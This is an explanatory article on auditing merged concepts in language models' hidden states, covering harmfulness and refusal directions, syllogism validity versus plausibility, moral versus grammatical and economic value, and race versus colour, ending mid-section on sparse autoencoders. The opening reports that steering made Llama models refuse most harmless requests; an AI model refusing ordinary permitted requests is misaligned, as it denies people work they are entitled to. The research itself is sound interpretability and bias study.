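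At the last token of the request, the hidden states grouped mainly by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, the states grouped mainly by whether the model refused. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. But in Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

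To separate the effects of harmfulness and refusal, Zhao and colleagues asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness produced "No", but steering away from refusal did not.

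The results for the harmfulness direction are strong evidence that it affects the model's judgement and doesn't just trigger refusals. The results for the refusal direction are less conclusive, because if that direction favours words like "No", it would keep the answer at "No" whether or not it also affected the model's judgement. Neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would distinguish these possibilities.

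The low cosine also needs careful interpretation, because the two directions come from different tokens and may differ partly for that reason. Cosine also varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine between harmfulness and refusal peaked around layer 12 and dropped in the late layers. The choice of examples matters as well. *There Is More to Refusal* computed one direction by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, and another by comparing refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones. Either could be called a "refusal direction", but their cosine was only about 0.1. The second direction was less stable, so noise may explain part of the gap, but the first clearly includes harmfulness as well as refusal.

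### How close two concepts should be

These measurements alone cannot show that an overlap is a fault, because related concepts such as politeness and formality should overlap somewhat. An auditor needs to decide beforehand how much the two concepts should overlap, and can then look for more overlap than that.

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) divided the average distance between two classes of sentences by the average distance within each class, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 for computer science and Shakespeare, 1.36 for information security and the theory of computation, and 1.01 for hateful and non-hateful tweets. They connect the low ratio for tweets to the ambiguity of hate speech, which trained annotators often disagree about. But the tweets all came from one collection about an election, while the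 other pairs differed in topic. The low ratio could reflect a failure of the model, an unclear concept or the shared subject matter.

Human judgements can supply a norm for some concepts. In *Stories in Space*, the model's distances between emotions correlated at 0.93 with distances calculated from people's ratings of how pleasant and intense each emotion is. This suggests that the model relates emotions much as people do. But with only 15 pairs, one pair could be much too close even though the overall correlation is high, so auditors should also compare each pair with its own norm.

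Human ratings are a poor standard where people are biased. If raters associate an accent with incompetence, a model that matches their ratings reproduces their bias. Logic gives a firmer standard for separating validity from plausibility, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on whether it is believable. For moral goodness and other kinds of value, people disagree about what the standard should be.

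## Two measured cases: validity with plausibility, and moral with other kinds of good

Two teams have applied most of these measurements to particular concepts and compared the results with the models' answers. One team studied logical validity and plausibility. The other studied moral goodness together with grammatical correctness and price, which, unlike morality, have clear standards.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

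People tend to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion, and to reject a good one when they don't. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi tested ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families for the same bias. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. They counted a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world.

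The table gives one argument of each kind and shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged arguments of that kind correctly, first when it answered directly and then when it reasoned step by step. The arguments assume that every category has at least one member.

| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. | Some dogs are canines. | 100.00% | 98.67% |
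| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. | Some dogs are cats. | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. | Some dogs are canines. | 67.50% | 86.67% |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. | No dogs are canines. | 98.04% | 100.00% |

The content effect measures how far plausibility sways the verdicts. It averages the accuracy gap for valid arguments and the gap for invalid ones:

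$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\big].$$

For Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers, the effect is ½[(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348. A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference, and 1 means it determines every verdict. The effect was positive for all ten models when they answered directly, ranging from 0.063 to 0.418.

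Models can have the same average content effect but make different errors. Qwen3-14B had a content effect of 0.213, and almost all of it came from rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions. Plausibility changed its accuracy on invalid arguments by only 6 percentage points. More capable models show less of the bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared 14 models and found a gap of less than 2 points in the best ones and up to 46.9 points in weaker ones.

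### The overlap in the hidden states

Bertolazzi and colleagues found the validity direction by difference in means, grouping the arguments by the model's own verdicts. For plausibility, they grouped single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", by whether the model labeled them true or false. They compared the two directions only at layers where steering with each one reversed more than three quarters of the model's verdicts.

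In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and plausibility had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. As controls, the researchers also computed directions for harmlessness and for whether one word names a broader category than another. One control had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 with validity, and the other had −0.12 to −0.17.

Bias in these labels could explain part of the overlap but cannot be the main cause. A biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible. The accuracies above imply that about 67% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Its validity direction would therefore include some plausibility even if the model represented the two concepts separately. But when the model reasoned step by step, the shares were almost equal (53% and 49%) and the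 overlap remained.

A more serious possibility is that the shared direction represents agreement. Just before the verdict, the model is about to write "valid" or "true" in one group and "invalid" or "false" in the other, so any direction from "no" to "yes" would show up in both subtractions. The two controls do not rule this out because "harmless" and "hypernym" (the answer for a broader category) are not ways of saying yes. An unrelated yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence is in French, would have been a better control.

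Cross-steering has the same ambiguity. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed most validity verdicts at some late layers, and the validity direction did the same to plausibility verdicts. Steering reversed more than 75% of verdicts in at least one layer of nine models, and about half in the tenth, Qwen3-4B. A general yes–no direction would produce the same result.

The steering was less extreme than in the mortgage experiment because the researchers added each direction at its original length. That length is the gap between statements the model calls true and false when asked about truth. But when the model is judging validity, a conclusion that happens to be true may move the hidden state much less than that.

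Bertolazzi and colleagues then tested whether more overlap goes with more bias. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, using three wordings of each prompt, which gave 57 usable combinations. In a regression with a separate baseline for each model, a cosine higher by 0.1 went with a content effect higher by about 0.056 (coefficient 0.557, p = 0.017). The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.10 to 1.01, so the relationship could be weak or strong. Biased labels may also explain part of the relationship, since they would raise the cosine between the two directions most in the most biased models.

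### Reasoning changes the verdicts but not the overlap

Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced the content effect across the ten models, for example from 0.348 to 0.095 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.017 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-32B, which had little bias to begin with, did not improve. The cosine between validity and plausibility did not change significantly (p = 0.625), and cross-steering still worked. A comparison of ten models could miss a small change in the cosine, but it would have detected one as large as the change in behaviour.

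One explanation is that reasoning strengthens the evidence for validity without separating validity from plausibility. Suppose a valid argument adds 2 to the model's verdict score and an implausible conclusion subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the model wrongly rejects the argument. If written reasoning raises the evidence for validity to 8, the conclusion still subtracts 3, but the total is 5 and the model correctly accepts the argument. The hidden states fit this explanation, since the groups for each verdict were tighter and further from the boundary between them after step-by-step reasoning. But the researchers read only the last token before the verdict, so they could not see how the two concepts interacted during the reasoning.

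If this account is right, the overlap matters mainly when the model has weak evidence of validity, and we cannot tell from the cosine alone how often that happens. Long reasoning can also suppress related biases. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models revise their beliefs, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. On one reasoning type, Qwen3-32B's bias was close to zero when it used extended thinking mode.

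### A correction that may mostly move the errors

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from direct answers. They averaged the hidden states over all validity prompts, subtracted the average over all plausibility prompts, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%.

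The model's accuracy on easy and hard arguments can be calculated from these figures. The reported accuracy is the average over the four kinds of argument. The content effect is the average accuracy on the two easy kinds, where validity and plausibility agree, minus the average on the two hard kinds. Before the correction, the model scored 99.0% on easy arguments and 64.2% on hard ones. If the researchers calculated the corrected accuracy in the same way, the scores afterwards were 85.8% and 78.6%, a loss of about 13 points on easy arguments and a gain of about 14 on hard ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 99.3% on easy arguments and 89.9% on hard ones.

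The correction seems to have worked much better in Qwen3-14B, where the reported content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The corrected accuracy is probably a copying error, because 96.70% is also the model's step-by-step accuracy in the paper's main results, where it equals the average of the four scores printed above it. An appendix gives the step-by-step accuracy as 98.47%, so the paper's figures for this model need checking anyway. Until someone checks them, the gain of 0.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B is the safer guide to how the correction affects accuracy.

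The correction is also weak evidence that overlap caused the bias. The added vector runs from one task to the other, not between the validity and plausibility directions, so it may just have made the model treat the prompt more like a validity question. The researchers chose the vector's strength and layer by how well they worked, so these are best-case results.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) targets the content more directly by training small networks to turn the hidden state for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" into the one for "All X need Y". The change depends on the sentence, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues added the same vector every time. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model only translates each argument into logical formulas, and a theorem prover decides whether it is valid.

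### Good deeds, good grammar and prices

People call a deed, a sentence and a bargain "good" without confusing the three. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models also keep these kinds of value separate. They described 17 actions in the first person, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote each action in four versions, ranging from perfect grammar to four or more errors, which made 68 sentences. Another 68 sentences described the same actions but varied the price of an irrelevant object. In the kidney donation sentences, for example, the nurse's watch ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

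People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but the two ratings were correlated in GPT-3.5 (r = 0.58) and Qwen2.5-7B (r = 0.46). On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence with an error ("my retirement saving") about paying for clean water.

The effect on ratings of economic value was even larger. When Qwen2.5-7B rated the objects without the sentences, its ratings correlated with retail prices at 0.78. When the objects appeared in the sentences, its economic ratings correlated much more strongly with its own moral ratings (0.73) than with the prices.

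The table shows correlations for eight of the 34 text-generating models in the expanded results. A model that keeps the concepts apart should have a correlation near 1 with people's grammar ratings, near 0 with morality, and high with the real price.

| Model | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Economic ratings and real price | Economic ratings and the model's moral ratings |
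|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Moral content had no significant effect on the grammar ratings of three large closed models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only a marginal effect on those of a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 0.042). It did not affect the economic ratings of any of the four. Among closed models, Cho and colleagues found moral–economic merging in GPT-3.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and, weakly, Mistral Medium 3.1. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, showed neither kind of merging, so public weights do not explain the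 difference.

The economic results are harder to interpret than the grammatical ones. The researchers compared the models with retail prices instead of human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would value a watch slightly less after reading about a crime. The prompt also asks the model to "rate the sentence" in terms of the value of the object in it. A weak model might have misunderstood the task and rated the sentence as a whole, which would not be evidence of a merged concept.

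### Why morality affects grammar but not the reverse

The merging went almost entirely one way, which cosine similarity cannot show because it is the same in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with people's grammar ratings.

The choice of sentences may explain some of it. Suppose the moral and grammatical directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. If the difference between the best and worst actions moves the hidden state 10 units along the moral direction, it also moves the grammar reading by 3. If grammatical errors move the state only 2 units along the grammar direction, they move the moral reading by 0.6. Morality then affects the grammar reading more than the errors do, while the errors barely affect the moral reading. Terrorism and kidney donation are extreme examples, so milder actions might have produced less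 spillover.

### Moral readings inside the model

Cho and colleagues found a direction for each kind of value by taking the difference in means over 48 contrasting pairs, such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store". They then projected the test sentences onto these directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral and grammatical readings were most strongly correlated at layer 21 (r = 0.75). At that layer, moral content changed the grammatical reading, but grammatical errors did not significantly change the moral reading. The model's ratings showed the same pattern.

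The moral direction may contain more than morality. Its positive examples include hiding a child from soldiers, while its negative examples include releasing a swarm of nanobots and faking a declaration of war. These groups also differ in subject matter and in how much they resemble science fiction.

The economic readings are less convincing. In Qwen2.5-7B, their correlation with the moral readings was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, so a single shared direction for "good" cannot explain both. The economic direction may not have measured price in these sentences. At layer 9, moral content had a large effect on the economic reading, but the object's price had no significant effect (p = 0.066). The researchers had derived the direction from object names alone, then read it at the last token of a full sentence, often long after the object was mentioned. By then, the hidden state may contain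 little about the object, such as the nurse's watch in a sentence about a kidney donation.

For closed models, the researchers used embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which return one vector for a whole text. In OpenAI's embeddings, positions on the grammar direction correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings and only 0.14 with their grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues suggest that closed chat models may therefore still have merged representations that do not affect their answers. This is speculative because the embedding models are different from the chat models. The grammar direction also hardly tracks grammar ratings, so it is weak evidence about how grammar overlaps with other concepts.

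### Removing the moral direction

Ablation gives stronger evidence that moral information interferes with the other judgements. Removing the moral direction from Qwen2.5-7B's middle layers lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios, so the direction affects moral judgement. The same intervention made the model's grammar ratings more accurate. The correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, still below the 0.78 for objects by themselves. Ratings of animals' sizes did not change in the same way.

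They got more consistent results by subtracting the direction twice, which reverses a state's position along it:

$$h' = h - 2\,(h \cdot u)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the moral direction with length 1. A state at 3 moves to −3 instead of 0. If this direction carried all the moral information, the reversal should simply have made cruel sentences look more grammatical than kind ones. The improvement suggests that it carried only part. For example, suppose that moral content adds 4 to the grammar reading, with half of that coming through this direction. Removing the direction leaves 2, while reversing it leaves 0 because the reversed half cancels the rest.

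Ablating the economic direction had no consistent effect on economic ratings. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the ratings already being inaccurate, so ablation could not make them much worse. The same result would also occur if the direction did not capture how the model judges price.

### Why concepts might merge

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models merge validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises, so the text contains few examples of one without the other. Cho and colleagues similarly suggest that models merge different kinds of value because people use "good" and other words of praise for many kinds of merit. Neither team tested its idea against training data. OLMo 3.1 32B would be a good model to start with, because it shows strong merging and its developers publish its training text.

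A model might instead learn the right procedure but fail to keep it separate from its knowledge of the world. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a study by Kim and colleagues (2025), who traced the components that models use for syllogisms and found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with world knowledge. This finding is compatible with the conjecture about training text, which concerns why such entanglement arises.

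Another explanation is that models use rarity as a sign of bad grammar. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in ordinary text, and so are first-person confessions of terrible crimes. Cho and colleagues therefore controlled for perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. They report a remaining correlation of .0491 with p < .001, but these numbers can't both be right, because a correlation that small across 68 sentences would have a p-value of about 0.7. Recalculating from their other correlations gives about .47, so they probably meant .491. If so, most of the link between morality and grammar is not due to rarity.

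Superposition could also contribute, if a model with too few dimensions for its concepts packs related ones close together. If so, models with longer hidden states should merge concepts less. But Qwen2.5-72B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers, merged morality with both grammar and price, while GPT-OSS 20B, with 2,880, merged it with neither. The comparison isn't entirely fair because GPT-OSS normally reasons in writing before it answers, and such reasoning reduced the bias in the syllogism study.

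Alignment training might merge kinds of value by rewarding answers that people prefer without specifying whether they are kinder, clearer or better written. It cannot be the only cause, because Cho and colleagues found correlated moral and grammatical readings in base models as well. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base and aligned versions were statistically indistinguishable at the layers where ablation had helped. In Mistral Small 24B, the two versions' correlations differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers reported. Since no correlation can exceed 1, gaps that large mean the correlation changed sign, so alignment training did more than strengthen an existing overlap. The syllogism study used only aligned models, so it cannot show when validity and plausibility merged. (Cho and colleagues suggest that overlapping values may also help explain why fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour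 can spread.)

### Where hidden states and answers disagreed

Output tests alone would have revealed the merging in most of these models. The syllogism study's internal measurements are most useful when a model reasons step by step. Someone who tested only Qwen3-14B's reasoned answers would have found a content effect of 0.017 and could reasonably have concluded that the model keeps validity and plausibility apart. The cosine and the cross-steering suggest that it may not, and that the bias could return when the model has no room to reason. The model's direct answers confirm this, with a content effect of 0.213.

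The value study contains a clearer case of merging that the output test did not detect. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, moral content had no significant effect on grammar ratings (p = 0.125 and 0.059), but it had a strong effect on the grammar readings in their hidden states (p < 0.001 in both). The effect on Qwen3-32B's ratings was close to significant, so a larger set of sentences might have revealed the merging without any internal test. The researchers also picked a favourable layer for each model, which makes an internal effect easier to find.

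For price, the mismatch ran the other way. Qwen3-14B's economic ratings correlated at 0.76 with its moral ratings, but moral content had no significant effect on the economic reading at the layer the researchers chose (p = 0.311). The object's price had no significant effect on that reading either (p = 0.341), so the direction had failed to measure economic value in these sentences. It therefore could not show whether economic value was merged with any other concept, though an auditor who looked only at the hidden states might have declared economic and moral value separate.

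## Finding a distinction the model fails to draw: race and colour

When two concepts each have a direction, an auditor can measure how far the directions overlap. But when one word has two senses, the model may barely represent one of them. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) identified such a case with "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or races. They argue that alignment training makes Llama 3, an open model from Meta, treat the words as colours when the context is unclear, and that this increases racial stereotyping.

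### Less explicit bias, more implicit bias

They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with negative qualities, guilt and weapons. In an implicit prompt, the model must write "black" after one of two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and "white" after the other. In the matching explicit prompt, it must rate its agreement with a statement that pairs the same words.

The bias score is the share of prompts on which the model produces or accepts the stereotype. An unbiased model should score about 50% on implicit prompts, where it has to choose a pairing for the words, and about 0% on explicit ones, where it can disagree.

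| Llama 3 70B | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Aligned model | 8.13% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues then made the implicit prompts less ambiguous. When they told the aligned model to consider black and white "purely as colors", it scored 93.6%, almost the same as before. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it scored only 38.5%. (Every response other than the stereotypical pairing counts as unbiased, so the 38.5% may reflect refusals as well as reversed pairings.)

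The base model's scores are harder to interpret, because a model that hardly follows the instructions would also score near 50%. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found that base models choosing between job candidates barely responded even to qualifications. Part of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may therefore come from the aligned model doing the word task more consistently. Greater consistency would not explain why names gave such a different result from colour words.

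### The race-blind score

To see which sense the models represent, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller 8B versions of Llama 3:

1. They asked the model, "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color", and recorded the probability of each answer. They chose "something" as the placeholder because it made the two probabilities nearly equal.
2. They ran the model on a prompt from the bias test and recorded the hidden state for "black" or "white" at one layer.
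3. They asked the question again, but replaced the hidden state for "something" at layer 2 with the recorded one.
4. They measured how much each probability had changed, repeated this with states from every layer, and averaged the changes.

The race-blind score is the average change for "color" minus the average change for "race":

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}.$$

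Suppose the answers "race" and "color" both start at 0.40 in a model with two layers. A state from one layer moves "race" to 0.30 and "color" to 0.50, and a state from the other moves them to 0.36 and 0.52. The average changes are −0.07 for "race" and +0.11 for "color", so the score is 0.11 − (−0.07) = 0.18. A positive score means the states favour the colour reading over the race reading, and a negative score means the reverse.

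| Words in the prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| The same words, described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names that signal race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words on implicit prompts score almost exactly the same as words described as colours. The two sets of results also have a correlation of 0.944 across layers.

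The score of −0.345 for names shows that the method can detect race in the aligned model, but this is an easy check because "DeShawn" is not a colour, so the model could choose "race" by elimination. Testing the word "black" in a sentence plainly about people would be a better check.

The base model fails even the easy check. Names score −0.038 and words described as colours score −0.022, so the method hardly distinguishes the clearest cases. Sun and colleagues interpret the near-zero scores as a sign that the base model represents both senses, but the model may just be bad at answering multiple-choice questions. The contrast between 0.188 and −0.022 is therefore weak evidence that alignment removed an earlier racial reading. Patching both models' states into the aligned model would be a fairer comparison, provided the base model's states still make sense there.

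In the implicit prompts, "black" appears both before and after the list that contains "grenade". Its hidden state at the first appearance cannot reflect "grenade", so an auditor who wants to know how the model represents "black" in context should use the second.

Sun and colleagues also used SelfIE to have the models describe their own hidden states. On implicit prompts, the aligned model mentioned race in 74.4% fewer descriptions than the base model did (an average of about 25 compared with 96). But it also mentioned race in 60% fewer descriptions on explicit prompts (about 52 compared with 130), where alignment had reduced bias in the 70B model. A low count of descriptions that mention race therefore does not by itself predict a biased answer.

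### Putting race back

If the model stereotypes because it misses the racial sense, supplying that sense should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the states for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into implicit prompts, ten layers at a time. In the aligned 8B model, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Substitution worked best in early layers. In layers 5 to 14, it reduced the link with negative words from 100% to 75%, with guilt from 100% to 82.5%, and with weapons from 90% to 70%. Substitution after layer 18 had little effect.

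Although the substituted states come from a real sentence, any substituted state might disrupt the word task and push the score towards 50%. As a control, the researchers should also have substituted states from a phrase such as "Color: black and white". If those reduced the bias equally, the racial content would not be the cause.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that use "black" and "white" ambiguously, with answers that treat the words as referring to race. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, a drop of 54.9 percentage points, compared with 26.1 points for substitution. The paper's introduction mistakenly attributes the larger drop to this kind of substitution, calling it a 54.9% reduction. Fine-tuning only the first 20 layers lowered implicit bias to 42.3%, and fine-tuning only the last 12 lowered it to 58.7%.

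Fine-tuning taught the model more than the second meaning of a word, though. One training answer states that White and Black employees experience workplace policies differently "due to disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". Another describes how societal biases affect Black and White leaders. The model may have become less biased because it learnt to talk about discrimination rather than because it learnt the second meaning. Training on neutral racial statements, such as census figures, would separate the two explanations.

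### Different models for behaviour and mechanism

Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race triggers a model's safeguards against biased answers, but reading "black" as a colour does not. This is meant to explain low explicit bias alongside high implicit bias, a pattern that appears in the aligned 70B model. They ran the patching and the interventions on the 8B model, which does not show that pattern. Its explicit bias was 61.1%, compared with 8.13% in the 70B model.

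The 8B model's results on explicit prompts are a problem for the explanation. Its states lean much less towards colour on these prompts than on implicit ones (0.005 compared with 0.188), yet it still accepted most of the stereotypes. Perhaps a model must recognise race to reject them, but the smaller model's safeguards are weak. However, fine-tuning the early layers also cut explicit bias to 11.5%, which suggests that the training supplied some of the missing safeguard. Repeating the patching on the 70B model would be the most useful next experiment.

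### Is a link with the colour black racial bias?

If the aligned model treats "black" as a colour, its answers may reflect the colour's conventional associations, such as mourning or evil, more than associations with Black people. The behavioural results support this objection. Colour prompts gave 93.6%, while names, which can only refer to people, gave 38.5%.

Tests of racial bias in people have a similar problem. In *Judgment is not color blind*, Kareklas, Brunel and Coulter (2013) used versions of the Implicit Association Test with black and white shapes, and found that both White and Black Americans favoured the colour white. In their student sample, White participants also favoured White faces (a score of 0.46), while Black participants had no clear preference (−0.02). After the researchers subtracted the part of each score that colour preference predicted, both groups favoured their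 own race, with scores of 0.16 and −0.21. The correction assumes that colour preference shapes racial preference, but racial preference may also shape colour preference, particularly since White participants preferred white shapes more strongly than Black participants did.

Sun and colleagues answer that an association is biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker intended. That standard is reasonable for published text, because a reader who sees "black" next to "criminal" cannot inspect the model's hidden states, but it is poor for predicting how the model will treat a person. The result for names is more informative about that, and it shows no bias against Black people.

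Word associations may still matter for decisions. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that stronger implicit associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks. This correlation does not show that confusion between race and colour causes the choices, so an auditor should test those decisions directly.

### Evidence from newer models

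*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Apsel and Jones gave a similar word task to four families of newer models. Their scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 as unbiased, so the 91.4% for Llama 3 70B would be about 0.83 on that scale. Without reasoning, every family scored at least 0.89 for linking "black" with negative words and at least 0.98 for linking it with guilt. The link with weapons was much weaker, at 0.14 in Llama 3.3 70B.

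Reasoning reduced the guilt score from 0.98 to 0.16 in Claude Opus 4.1. The score was far lower in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.09) than in GPT-4.1 (1.00), although those models may differ in other ways. Scores for "light" and "dark" stayed close to 1 throughout. Apsel and Jones suggest that these words have strong non-social meanings, whereas "black" next to words about guilt is more clearly racial. This fits the idea that models suppress stereotypes they detect, but the study measured only outputs.

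Telling Llama, the model family that Sun and colleagues studied, to think step by step made no difference. That result means little, because the same prompt told Llama to write nothing except the word pairs.

Recognising race can also cause a different harm, by leading a model to dismiss some people's reports more often than others'. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how far to trust another participant's report of a coloured chip. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the participant was Black and 9% when the participant was white. When it did assess the report, it trusted Black participants slightly more than white participants. Claude Opus 5 never treated a report as worthless.

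The effect depended on the word used. The models' explanations cited identity in 65% of the dismissals for "Black" and 70% for "afrodescendiente", a Spanish term for the same group, but in none for "negro", the Spanish translation of "Black". A model's written explanations don't reliably show what it computes, but these results suggest that a safeguard can depend on vocabulary, as Sun and colleagues propose. They also suggest that making a model recognise race more often could lead it to ignore some people's evidence.

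Alignment also does not make models less responsive to race in general. Wang and colleagues stated candidates' race outright and found that alignment increased the advantage of Black candidates about fivefold. In Olmo-3-32B, the internal effect of race on the decision hardly changed in early layers but grew in deeper ones. The Llama 3 finding is therefore best understood as a claim about ambiguous words.

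### Why erasing race can be the wrong remedy

Removing a concept from a model's judgement can backfire when the model fails to recognise a second sense of a word, though an auditor might reasonably try it when plausibility interferes with validity. Suppose the colour sense of "black" adds 3 to the score for pairing it with "guilty", and recognising a reference to race subtracts 5. The total is −2, so the model avoids the pairing. Erasing the concept of race removes the subtraction, so the total becomes 3 and the model makes the stereotyped pairing again.

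Sun and colleagues added racial information but did not test removing it, so their evidence against erasure is indirect. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed the racial gaps in interview rates by erasing racial information, which is a counterexample to any general rule against erasure. In their case, the names clearly signalled race, and the racial information was changing the decisions. When words are ambiguous, racial information may instead prevent a biased answer.

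Erasure also causes errors when group differences are relevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) found that instructions to be unbiased could make models reverse correct answers to avoid acknowledging legitimate differences between groups. Telling a model to ignore race also has a different effect from withholding that information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such instructions mostly reduced bias but made the answers less like those the models gave when they had no information about race or gender.

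Before choosing a remedy, an auditor can add racial information to some test prompts and remove it from others, making equally large edits to unrelated information as controls. If removal reduces the bias, erasure may help. If removal increases the bias and addition reduces it, the model should be made to distinguish race from colour more clearly. When race is irrelevant to a decision, leaving it out of the input is simpler than either edit, though an applicant's college or address may still reveal it.

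## Searching for merged concepts without knowing which to look for

Sun and colleagues could test for a confusion between race and colour because they already suspected one. Probes and differences in means can find only concepts that someone has named. A longer list of names helps, but 1,000 concepts make 499,500 pairs to check, and a merge involving an unlisted concept would still go unnoticed. Some newer tools start from the hidden states and don't need concepts to be named until afterwards.

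### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of a model's hidden states. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds the features' directions back together:

$$f = r\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

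Here $r$ turns negative numbers into 0, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed state. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

so it rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. (Many newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the most active features.) None of this needs labels. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

A merged concept would appear as one feature that is active on two unrelated kinds of text, such as "black" in paint catalogues and "black" in census reports. But such a feature may instead represent the word itself, which the model must represent whichever sense is meant, while other features represent the senses. The dictionary may also be too small to give each sense its own feature. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "bank" in both finance and geography. In a larger dictionary,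 it may split into "investment bank" and "river bank", or into detectors for the word "bank" in any context, which provide no information about the senses.

### How a small dictionary creates a merge

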